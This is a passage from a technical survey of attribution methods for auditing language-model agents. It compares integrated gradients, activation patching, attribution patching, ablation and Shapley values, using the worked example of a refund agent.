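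The reference can also be an average embedding. Sarpong and Commey list the population mean among the common references, along with samples from the training data. Like the zero vector, the average doesn't correspond to a word, but using it removes whatever all embeddings have in common from the difference $e_t - e'_t$, so a token's score reflects how the token differs from a typical one. Sampling several real texts and averaging the scores avoids dependence on any single reference, but requires a full set of steps for each text.

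We can also use the edited prefixes from context ablation as baselines. Suppose the baseline is the refund record in which a memory about gift wrapping replaces the memory of praised refunds, and both memories have the same number of tokens. Both ends of the path are then real text. The scores add up to 2.59, the effect that replacement had on the action score, and all of it goes to the memory's tokens because every other token is the same at both ends. How the 2.59 is divided within the memory is less meaningful, since it depends on which words about gift wrapping and refunds happen to share a position.

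An investigator also has to decide which tokens to blank. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used integrated gradients to find what makes a model classify a prompt as a test. It used a zero baseline and 50 steps to explain the difference between the logits for "Evaluation" and "Deployment". It set the gradients of its own instructions to zero, so that only the tokens of the prompt under study received scores. Zeroing these gradients is different from leaving the instructions intact along the path. If the baseline also blanks the instructions, the remaining scores no longer add up to the total, and the model processes damaged instructions for most of the path.

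### Points on the path that are not text

Even with a good baseline, the points between it and the real prefix don't correspond to any text. Halfway between "refund" and zero, for example, the embedding may not be near any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) proposed a path that stays closer to real words. The procedure picks a word near the current point, adjusts any numbers in that word's embedding that fall outside the range between the input and the baseline, and continues from there. For BERT on one set of film reviews, this reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.302 to 0.173. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead spaces points evenly along the straight line, then looks for a word near each one.

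Sanyal and Ren reported that their method, using padding as the baseline, gave better explanations than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask as the baseline, the ordinary straight path did better than their method on nearly every measure. This suggests that the choice of baseline accounted for much of the original problem.

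His own concern is that all the words fade at once, so the model reads a whole sentence of blends, whose meaning may differ from the original. He therefore moves one word at a time and leaves the others intact. By completeness, a word's score before he rescales the scores across the sentence equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. This is the leave-one-out score with a mask as the replacement, and a single extra run would give it without gradients. The path affects only how the score is divided among the numbers in the word's embedding, which few people want to know.

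An appendix to *Jacobian Scopes* gives the most specific warning about using integrated gradients on newer models. With a zero baseline and 20 steps, the method gave large scores to tokens near the start of the text and obscured "Columbia", which plain gradient saliency had picked out. The problem came from the beginning of the path, where the embeddings are about 1% of their real size and the model's gradients are very large and concentrated on the earliest positions. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues attribute the concentration to the "attention sink", the tendency of these models to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens whatever they contain. Normalisation probably contributes to the size of the gradients. Llama models rescale the numbers at each position before every layer, which turns a tiny change to a near-zero embedding into a large one.

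This analysis examines one example in detail, and it measures each token by the length of its vector of scores instead of their sum. The usual formula adds the scores, which might reduce the distortion because large positive and negative scores can cancel. *GrAInS* (2025), which looks for influential tokens to steer a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. It is too early to rule out integrated gradients for language models, but anyone who uses a zero baseline should check how much of each score comes from the first few steps.

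### From token scores to span scores

An auditor of the refund wants to compare whole spans, such as the memory and the tool result, rather than individual tokens. If a span has $n$ tokens with scores $c_1, \dots, c_n$, its score could be the sum $\sum c_t$, the mean $\frac{1}{n}\sum c_t$, or, as a compromise, the sum divided by the square root of the length, $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum c_t$.

The sum, the mean and the square-root version can rank the same two spans differently. Suppose a long span has $k$ times as many tokens as a short one, and its average token score is $1/r$ of the short span's, where both averages are positive and $r > 1$. The mean ranks the short span higher. The sum ranks the long span higher if $k > r$, and the square-root version does if $\sqrt{k} > r$. A tool result a hundred times as long as the memory would therefore rank higher by the sum if its average score were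 more than a hundredth of the memory's, and by the square-root version if it were more than a tenth. Tool results often run to thousands of tokens, so the choice between these methods can easily determine which span auditors blame.

Summing the token scores preserves completeness, and the memory's total is the same whether we treat it as one span or as five sentences. The sum is also the natural choice for comparison with leave-one-out, which removes all of a span's tokens together. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt n$ makes sense if most token scores are noise around zero, since the sum of $n$ independent errors grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The mean finds where influence is most concentrated, but uninformative words lower it, so adding a polite sentence to the memory would reduce the memory's score even if that sentence had no effect on the refund.

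Gradient saliency makes the problem worse because its token scores are never negative. Even a span of irrelevant tokens gets a higher total as it gets longer, and dividing by $\sqrt n$ doesn't fully correct for this. Signed scores can cancel within a span. For example, the scores for a memory that praises refunds and also warns against them might sum to nearly zero even though both sentences affected the action, so it helps to look at the token scores before relying on the total.

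### Replacing an internal state

Activation patching changes a state in the middle of a run instead of changing the input. It needs two prompts, an original and an altered one, and works as follows for a single state:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the internal states.
2. Run one of the prompts again. At the chosen layer and position, overwrite the state with the stored state from the other prompt.
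3. Let the model recompute everything that depends on that state, in this layer's successors and at later positions.
4. Measure the output and compare it with the same prompt's output without the replacement.

Write $x$ for the original prefix, $x'$ for the altered one, and $h(x)$ for the state of interest when the model reads $x$. Putting the altered run's state into the original run measures

$$F\big(x \mid h \leftarrow h(x')\big) - F(x).$$

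Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call this noising. The reverse, denoising, puts the original run's state into the altered run:

$$F\big(x' \mid h \leftarrow h(x)\big) - F(x').$$

Noising tests whether the refund depends on this state when everything else in the original run is in place. Denoising tests whether this state is enough to bring the refund back when everything else comes from the altered run. If two states carry the same information, noising either one may show no effect, because the other still works, while denoising either may restore the refund. If the refund needs both states, the pattern reverses. A zero in one direction is therefore not evidence that a state is irrelevant, and a report should say which direction it used. (The vocabulary varies. "Clean" usually means the prompt on which the behaviour occurs, and "corrupted" or "noise" the altered one.)

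Repeating the procedure for every layer and position gives a map of the effects. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, builds such a map by putting uncorrupted states into the corrupted run one position at a time. It also patches all the corrupted positions together at each layer, and then all the other positions together. Sorting the positions by their effect showed that a small subset accounted for most of the repair.

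For the refund, activation patching gives a number for each layer and position, which measures how far the action score moves towards its value in the other run. The choice of prompts determines some of these numbers in advance. Suppose the altered prompt again has the memory about gift wrapping, with the same number of tokens. The policy and the question come before the memory, so their states are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. The policy may still have influenced the refund, but testing that requires another pair of prompts, in which the policy differs.

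At the input, only the memory's tokens differ, and patching all of their embeddings is the same as replacing the text. After the last layer, only the positions from which the model predicts the call's tokens can affect the call. The memory's influence therefore has to reach those positions in the layers between, and patching shows at which layers and through which intermediate positions it moves. If patching a state at the word "delayed" restores the refund, that state has picked up information from the memory. The word is the same in both prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the delay mattered.

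The state at one position combines the outputs of many components, which investigators often patch separately. One such component is an attention head, which is one of several independent attention calculations in a layer, each with its own weights. Patching one head's output can show that this head moved the relevant information. Patching whole states can't show this. Investigators can also patch several neighbouring layers together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) points out that this may keep corrupted information from re-entering within the patched layers, so the result can differ from that of patching each layer separately.

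### The contrast and the output measure

Patching detects only what differs between the two runs, so the altered prompt determines what is tested, as the replacement text does in context ablation. Using the gift-wrapping memory will produce a map that mixes states carrying the word "refund" with states carrying the approval, while using the memory of complaints about refunds isolates the states that distinguish praise from complaint.

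Many experiments use a task called indirect object identification, in which the contrast between paired prompts is unusually clean. The model reads a prompt such as "Then, Tom and Mary went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) makes a pair by swapping the two people's roles and keeping every other token the same. Both prompts are ordinary text with definite answers.

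An older way to make the altered run is to add random noise to some of the embeddings. This needs no second text, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* warns that the model was not trained on such noise and that the results could be illusory. The paper also tests corrupting different words of the same sentence, on the expectation that this traces different information through the model and so gives different locations.

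The same paper recommends measuring the difference between two logits, here "Mary" minus "Tom". A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change this difference, but measuring the "Mary" logit alone would wrongly suggest that the component favors "Mary" over "Tom". The paper advises against measuring probability because it can miss components that work against the answer. If the refund's probability is already near zero in an altered run, a state that makes the refund even less likely can lower that probability only slightly.

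For the refund agent, a suitable measure might be the logit for the name of the refund tool minus the logit for the name of the tool that sends a tracking link, at the first token where the two names differ. This measures the choice of tool and ignores the order number and the amount. The action score for the whole call is closer to what context ablation measures, and is better for comparing methods on the same record. Whichever measure an investigator uses, the two prompts must give clearly different values, or patching has no difference to restore.

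### Prompts of different lengths

Patching requires knowing which state in one run corresponds to which state in the other. That's easy when the prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in only a few. But if the new memory is three tokens longer, every later token moves three places, so patching by position number would insert the state of the wrong token.

The simplest solution is to write a replacement with the same number of tokens as the original. We can check the count with the model's own tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), since two words of similar length may split differently. When an equal count is impossible, we can match tokens by role instead of position. For example, we can match the word "delayed" in one tool result with the same word in the other, and the last token of one prefix with the last token of the other. This covers everything after the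 memory, but individual tokens inside the memory have no natural match, so the map has a gap where the influence begins. Matched states may also carry traces of their original positions, so it's sensible to include a control pair whose prompts differ in length but not in relevant content.

Deleting a span makes patching harder than replacing it does, because the span's states have no counterpart in the other prompt. This problem can be severe for agents. If a changed memory leads the agent to make another tool call, the two records soon stop matching, and there may be no sensible way to pair their states. In such cases, patching works best at a single decision, with the history after the changed memory kept the same in both prompts.

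### Removing a component altogether

Ablating a component needs only one prompt, because the investigator replaces the component's output with a constant instead of a state from another run. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of texts. Optimal ablation searches for the constant that keeps the model's performance on the task as high as possible. Since the possible constants include zero and the mean, optimal ablation lowers performance no more than zero or mean ablation does on the texts used for the search.

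Zero and mean ablation differ from patching in how much they remove. A state at the end of the refund prefix may contain the decision to refund, the correct format for a tool call and the fact that the text is in English. Patching from the gift-wrapping prompt changes only what differs between the prompts, so it leaves the format and the language alone. Zero ablation removes everything, so the refund's score might collapse because the model can no longer write a tool call. Mean ablation keeps what the component contributes to every text in the collection, but the mean may be a state that the model never produces on any of them. Kramár and colleagues restrict their definition to states from an actual run, which excludes zero and mean ablation.

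Ablation is a broader test than patching because it shows whether the model needs the component for this action at all. Patching can't show this when the component performs the same function in both prompts.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each state, and a long prefix can have well over 100,000 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the state moves from its original to its altered value, so that the effect of noising is the difference between the states times the slope:

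$$F\big(x \mid h \leftarrow h(x')\big) - F(x) \;\approx\; \big(h(x') - h(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial h}.$$

The states come from one run on each prompt, and the slopes come from one backward pass on the original. To estimate denoising, the backward pass must be done on the altered run instead, and the difference between the states changes sign. The two estimates generally differ because they use slopes from different runs. In the refund example, the result is a map over layers and positions, in the same units as the map from activation patching, but every entry is an estimate.

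Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the leading part of the straight-line estimate's error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the state and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the state. This term measures how much the output curves along the path, and they compute it with one more backward pass. The ratio of its size to that of the original estimate indicates which entries of the map are doubtful, and they correct those entries by adding the term. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and repeat the calculation at each one.

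The method can fail completely, depending on the output measure. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the unpatched run. KL divergence is zero before any change and never negative, so it starts at a minimum, where every slope is zero, which gives every component a score of zero. The logit difference and the action score don't have this problem.

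That paper also introduced edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components rather than the components themselves. If an attention head in layer 3 feeds heads in layers 7 and 9, a single score for the layer 3 head can't show which route mattered. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in what one component sends to another by the slope of the output with respect to the receiver's input. It keeps the connections with the largest absolute products as a "circuit", a small part of the network that is supposed to produce the behaviour. A variant, whose formula appears in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), uses the path from integrated gradients and averages the slopes over a series of blends between the altered and original prompts' embeddings before multiplying.

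Kramár and colleagues propose AtP\*, which fixes two problems that can make attribution patching overlook an important component. The first occurs when an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, so its slope is nearly flat even though a large change would shift it. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched values and uses slopes only for the rest of the network. The second occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. A small error in one estimate can then make their sum wrongly appear to be almost zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the slopes through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Kramár and colleagues still treat the resulting scores as a shortlist. They actually patch the highest-ranked components to remove false alarms, then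 patch random groups of the rest to estimate whether they have missed any with a large effect.

RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the difference between the two states but replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. That technique works backwards from the output, dividing it at each layer among the parts that contributed. Its rules aim to keep the total constant across layers. During the backward pass, RelP treats attention weights, the scaling factors in normalisation and part of each activation function (the nonlinear step inside a feed-forward network) as constants. Where two signals multiply each other, each gets half the credit. These simplifications remove the steepest and flattest parts of the slope, which often make the ordinary estimate unreliable.

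Sundararajan and colleagues criticise relevance propagation because it can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input but are built differently. This is a fair objection when the method is used to divide credit among the words of a prefix. It has less force against RelP, since activation patching is supposed to depend on how the network is built. However, RelP's rules must suit the architecture, so a model with a new type of layer may need a new rule before RelP can be used on it.

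## What theory says about agreement between the methods

Context ablation, integrated gradients and activation patching each compare the model's output at two settings of some variables, which may be spans of text, embeddings or internal states. One setting is the value from the recorded run, and the other is a reference that stands for absence or for an alternative. The methods differ in the reference they use and in how they treat the other variables.

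To measure the effect of one variable, leave-one-out and noising keep the other variables at their real values, while denoising keeps them at the reference. Prefix gain keeps the earlier spans and leaves out the later ones. Integrated gradients moves all the variables together and credits each with the change its own movement produces. Unlike these methods, gradient saliency uses only the slope at the real input and has no second setting.

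### When the methods agree

Suppose the output is a linear function of the variables, $F(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$. Moving variable $i$ from its reference value $z'_i$ to its real value $z_i$ changes the output by

$$w_i\,(z_i - z'_i),$$

whatever the other variables are. Leave-one-out, prefix gain, integrated gradients and both directions of patching all give this number, except that noising reverses its sign. Attribution patching gives it too, because a straight-line estimate of a straight line is exact. Gradient saliency gives only $|w_i|$, so its top-ranked variable may be one that barely differs from its reference.

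To agree, the methods also have to use the same reference. Suppose a linear model's embeddings are single numbers, the embedding of "refund" is 3, and $w$ is 2. The word then scores $2 \times (3 - 0) = 6$ against a baseline of zero, but $2 \times (3 - 2.5) = 1$ against a mask embedding of 2.5.

Sarpong and Commey describe a less obvious disagreement about references, over how to replace an absent variable. "Marginal" absence replaces it with a draw from a reference collection, regardless of the remaining text. "Conditional" absence uses a replacement that is likely given the remaining text. The two coincide only if the variables are independent. If customers with late parcels usually have memories that mention refunds, a conditional replacement will often mention refunds too, so the refund agent's memory will look less important than it does when a random customer's memory replaces it.

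In any model, linear or not, patching a span's embeddings at the input layer is the same as replacing its text if every token keeps its position, so noising and denoising agree there, apart from the sign. Putting the gift-wrapping memory's embeddings into the refund run recreates the gift-wrapping run exactly, and the opposite swap recreates the refund run. This agreement ends by a middle layer, because later positions already contain information from the memory, and patching the memory's own positions doesn't change that information.

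### One order or all orders

Write $v(S)$ for the action score when the prefix contains only the spans in the set $S$. The prefix gain of a span is the rise in $v$ when it joins the spans before it, which is its marginal contribution in one order, the order of the record. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, averages the marginal contribution over all the orders in which the spans could arrive:

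$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of spans, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the spans in $S$ come before span $i$.

In the refund example, the policy and the question stay fixed, and the memory and the tool result can be added in either order. The memory contributes 3.40 if added first and 2.77 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.09. The tool result contributes 0.92 if added first and 0.29 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.60. The two values sum to 3.69, the total rise. The scores from integrated gradients also sum to the total change, a property called completeness.

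ContextCite's weights average each span's effect over random removals that make every subset of spans equally likely, whereas the Shapley value makes every order of adding the spans equally likely. With two spans, the two averages are equal. With three spans that produce an effect of 1 only when all three are present, each Shapley value is 1/3. Each ContextCite weight tends towards 1/4 (ignoring the penalty), because a quarter of the subsets contain both of the other spans, so the three weights add up to only three quarters of the effect.

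For agents, averaging over orders includes scores for records that could never occur, because some orders put a tool result before the request that led to it. Prefix gain avoids this by keeping to the order of the record.

### Two spans that depend on each other

Real models are not linear, and different methods explain them differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Two small examples show how methods can disagree without any error.

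Let $x$ and $y$ represent two spans, each with value 1 if its span is present and 0 if it is absent. In the first example, the action needs both spans, so $F = xy$. The spans might be a policy that allows refunds for late parcels and a tool result that reports a delay. In the second, either span is enough, so $F = x + y - xy$, as with two copies of the same instruction.

Integrated gradients moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with both variables equal to $\alpha$. The slope with respect to $x$ is $y = \alpha$ when the action needs both spans, and $1 - y = 1 - \alpha$ when either suffices. The integrals are the same:

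$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12.$$

The table gives the scores of $x$ and $y$, in that order, where $x$ comes first in the record. For patching, each variable stands for one internal state, and the altered run sets both variables to 0. The noising score is the size of the drop.

| Method | Action needs both | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
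| Noising | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Denoising | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prefix gain | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Every row is correct for the comparison it makes. Shapley values and integrated gradients never miss a span here, but they give identical scores to opposite situations. If the action needs both spans, removing either one prevents it, and if either suffices, removing one does nothing. An auditor who wants to prevent the next unwanted refund has to know which situation applies. Running the model on all four combinations settles it, through the interaction

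$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0).$$

The interaction between two spans equals one span's leave-one-out score minus the effect of adding that span on its own. It is +1 when the action requires both spans, −1 when either one is enough, and 0 when their effects add.

Shah tested the same arithmetic on a simulated agent that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Redrawing both steps lowered the chance of failure by 0.91, which implies that each step, when redrawn, goes wrong again with probability 0.3. Redrawing one step while the other stays bad lowers the chance of failure by 0.7, and two such effects sum to 1.4, more than the total of 0.91. If the other step has already been redrawn, the effect is only 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and two such effects sum to 0.42, less than the total. Shah's estimated Shapley values for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 for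 each, and a third, irrelevant step scored about zero.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in the table only because of how the two functions behave between 0 and 1. The function $x^2y$ has the same value as $xy$ for all four combinations of spans, so its Shapley values are also ½ and ½, but integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $x$ and 1/3 to $y$. Two models could therefore respond identically to every text an investigator writes and still have different integrated gradients.

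### Saturation

A gradient can miss a large effect even when there is only one variable. Suppose the probability of the action is the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and an intervention moves $z$ from 6 to −6. The probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only $p(1-p) = 0.00247$, so the gradient estimate is −12 × 0.00247 = −0.030, about 3% of the true change. The slope at −6 is the same, so using that end gives the same estimate. Integrated gradients includes the steep middle of the curve, so it recovers the full −0.995 if it takes enough steps.

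Zhang and Wang's second-order correction would add −0.177, for a total of −0.21, which is still far too small. But the correction is six times the original estimate, which is the sign of trouble they recommend checking for.

The output measure matters just as much. If we measure the logit $z$, the gradient estimate of −12 is exact. If we measure the log-probability, the true change is −6.00, and the gradient estimate from $z = 6$ is too small by a factor of 200. The estimate for the opposite move, starting at $z = -6$, is twice the true change.

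Saturation can also make additive evidence look redundant. Suppose the logit $z$ starts at −6 and each of two copies of the praise for refunds adds 12, whether or not the other is present. Removing one copy lowers $z$ from 18 to 6, but the probability hardly falls because either copy alone is enough to bring it close to 1.

### Causes that single interventions miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that intervening on one component at a time systematically misses certain causes. In an example he takes from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by the usual test, whether the effect would have happened anyway, neither throw caused it to break.

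In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller's examples from language models are backup attention heads, which contribute little until someone disables the heads that normally perform the same function. He expects ordinary ablation to find the main head and miss the backup. But if the backup made up for the whole loss, ablation would miss the main head too.

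He also warns that dependence may not carry through a chain of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, suppose a fraud alert makes an agent verify an order, and the agent issues a refund once the order passes. It would have issued the refund without the alert too. So even if context ablation shows that a memory changes an internal state, and patching shows that this state changes the action, the memory may not change the action. We have to test that directly, unless all of the memory's influence passes through that state.

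Mueller recommends both disabling a component when it is active and activating it when it is not. Together, these tests would find both variables in both examples in the table above. But they fail if the action requires any two of three variables. Removing one from the full set leaves two, so the action still occurs, and adding one to the empty set doesn't produce it. Both tests therefore give zero for all three variables, although their Shapley values are 1/3 each. Mueller accepts that some search over sets of components may be necessary, and that testing every combination is impossible.

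He considers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many candidates. He replies that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missing causes would not be a random sample. The second is that networks are continuous, so a redundant cause should still have a small effect. He replies that researchers usually keep only effects above some threshold, which discards the small ones.

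Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had found simultaneous redundancy like that in the bottle example in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component can be detected. This makes redundancy somewhat less worrying for internal components, but not for text, because agents' records constantly repeat information, like the reservation number in the airline example.

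### Interaction inside the network

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply the interaction formula to patching. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to what the position already held, so information can always travel around the component an investigator patches. Treat the component's state $h$ as one variable and everything that bypasses it as the other. The drop from noising then equals the rise from denoising plus the interaction:

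$$I = F(x) - F\big(x \mid h \leftarrow h(x')\big) - F\big(x' \mid h \leftarrow h(x)\big) + F(x').$$

They call the denoising result the "pure" effect and describe noising as that effect combined with an interaction. In their own results, each direction misses components that the other finds, so "pure" shouldn't be taken to mean that denoising is the correct measurement.

The interaction is zero if the two prompts give the component the same state, if everything that bypasses the component stays the same, or if the two effects add. The directions agree at the input layer because the second condition holds there: the span's embeddings carry the entire difference between the prompts. When none of the three conditions holds, the interaction can grow with the size of both changes and with the curvature of the rest of the network.

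Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by noising and by denoising and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when the altered prompt differed more. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. The choice between noising and denoising therefore matters less when the two prompts are similar, but similar prompts also test a narrower difference.

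The same study uses this formula to explain why the backup heads score low under noising. Their interaction is negative, as it is when either of two spans is enough on its own. Denoising, in turn, gives scores near zero to heads that matter only when other heads are active. Scores for single components also fail to predict the effect of removing many components together. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

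Some tests of patching avoid this difficulty by accident. Researchers often use small transformers compiled from written programs because they already know the correct circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so good results in these tests may not carry over to trained models.

### Patching a component and removing it

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network with no interactions. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which every component adds its own contribution to the internal state and a linear readout gives a score. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the strength of component $i$ on prompt $x$, and $\beta_i$ the effect of one unit of that strength on the score. Patching the component from prompt $x_A$ into the run on prompt $x_B$ changes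 the score by

$$\beta_i\,\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big),$$

and removing it from the run on $x_B$ changes the score by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$. Patching measures a contrast between two prompts, while ablation measures a level on one prompt, and neither limits the size of the other. A component that contributes 5 on both prompts has a patching effect of zero and an ablation effect of −5.

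Khemais's central example, adapted to the refund, has two components, and the agent issues a refund if their total contribution is positive. Each component contributes 1 on the refund prompt and −½ on the gift-wrapping prompt, so the totals are 2 and −1. Patching either component from the refund run into the gift-wrapping run raises the total to 1 − ½ = ½, which is enough to make the agent issue a refund. Removing either component does not change the decision in either run, because the total stays negative (−½) in the gift-wrapping run and positive (1) in the refund run.

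Since this model is additive, the methods would agree if they used the same reference. They disagree because patching inserts the value from the other prompt, while ablation inserts zero. The gap doesn't come from altering the weights behind every run instead of altering a single run, which is how Khemais describes the difference. Another proof in the same paper shows that editing one component's output weights gives the same result, at every point in the network, as making the equivalent edit to its activation.

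The proof assumes that the other components stay the same after the removal, which is false in a transformer, where later layers recompute their outputs. Khemais derives the resulting error for an attention head and the feed-forward network in the same layer. He also compared patching with ablation in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. Patching one site changed the answer in 85% of cases, while ablating the weights behind it left 57% of answers correct. This shows that the two methods can disagree in a trained network, but it isn't an example of redundancy, because the search found only one sufficient site.

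Khemais also measured the interaction in 39 ablations to see whether it predicts when the idealised model fails. Larger interactions went with worse predictions (a rank correlation of −0.83), but a cut-off that separated good predictions from bad ones in the original 14 ablations did not hold in the other 25.

### What complete scores cannot determine

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that completeness, one of the main attractions of integrated gradients, can also make scores uninformative. Its theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness, with a baseline that may be an average over many inputs, and a second property the paper calls linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its function alone. Integrated gradients has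 both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values.

The theorem concerns what the model does when one feature moves within a small neighbourhood of its real value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. It makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its real value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood.
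2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough.

Take any rule that looks only at the scores and decides between two candidate behaviours. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour and sensitivity its worst-case chance of recognising the other. Then

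$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves ½ on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

A function of one feature shows why. Completeness fixes the feature's score at $F(x) - F(x')$, whatever the slope near $x$. We can choose any behaviour near $x$ and still make this difference any number by changing the function between there and the baseline $x'$. A function that rises at $x$ and one that falls there can therefore both give the feature a score of 1.

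Because a worst case over all possible networks may not be informative about trained ones, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to trained networks, though none of the experiments used a language model.

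A better reply is that the theorem is about small changes near the real input, while an auditor usually asks about removing or replacing text. If the baseline is the record with the gift-wrapping memory, the auditor is asking about the baseline itself, and completeness gives the total effect exactly. This defence works only when the baseline changes a single span. If it blanks several, identical scores can go with opposite effects of removal, as the two-span table shows. The formal theorem doesn't apply directly to a span that is either present or absent, because a variable with two values has none between the neighbourhood of the real input and the baseline.

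The paper also identifies exceptions. The methods it considers recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. For a sufficiently small change in a feature, the gradient always correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to that feature, but deleting a sentence is not a small change.

For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect such an effect with 92% probability. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries. A question about removing one particular span is much easier to answer because it specifies the altered input, so one run of the model is enough.

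*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes changing how the model is trained instead. It calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Gradients fail the first condition unless the model is nearly linear over the change of interest. The paper's own model meets the second because it learned to fill in masked tokens, but this doesn't solve redundancy. A token's score is the output with the token minus the output with a mask in its place. This is leave-one-out, so two copies of an instruction could still both score zero.

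### What each method can localise

These results limit what an investigator can infer from each kind of score. For instance, comparing noising with denoising shows that a component interacts with something else, but identifying what it interacts with requires patching components at the same time.

| Method | Text span | Token | Layer | Component | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Yes, but misses redundant spans | Possible, but often breaks the sentence | No | No | Only with joint removals |
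| Prefix gain | Yes, for one order | Possible, by cutting at each token | No | No | No; the later span gets the credit |
| ContextCite, Shapley values | Yes, as an average | Rarely practical | No | No | No; averaging hides its sign |
| Gradient saliency | Poorly; favours long spans | Yes, for tiny changes | No | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, by adding token scores | Yes, relative to the baseline | No | No | No; the path divides it |
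| Activation patching | Only if the prompts differ in that span alone | Position of a state, not its source | Yes | Yes | Yes, with both directions or joint patches |
| Attribution patching | As for activation patching | As for activation patching | Estimate | Estimate | No; assumes a straight line |
| Component ablation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only with joint ablations |

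## Tests on records where the cause is known or annotated

An auditor choosing between prefix gain and leave-one-out will want to know which finds the right cause more often. Measuring this requires records in which the cause has already been identified. Researchers can program a simulated agent to fail for a reason they choose, or they can have people or language models read the records of real agents and mark the cause. The cause is certain in a simulation, but simulated agents are far simpler than real ones. Annotations of real agents' records depend on the reader's judgement.

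### Simulated agents with a planted cause

Shah argues that nobody should trust an attribution method until it has been checked against a case with a known answer, and includes such cases with the Causal Agent Replay tool. The tool's basic intervention resamples one step of a run and everything after it. A user-written function then scores each new run between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the agent issued a refund.

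Suppose only the middle step of a three-step run matters, and the agent chooses badly there 40% of the time, as it did in the recorded run. If we redraw the first or middle step and rerun the steps after it, the outcome is bad in 40% of reruns, down from 100%. Redrawing the last step leaves the outcome bad every time.

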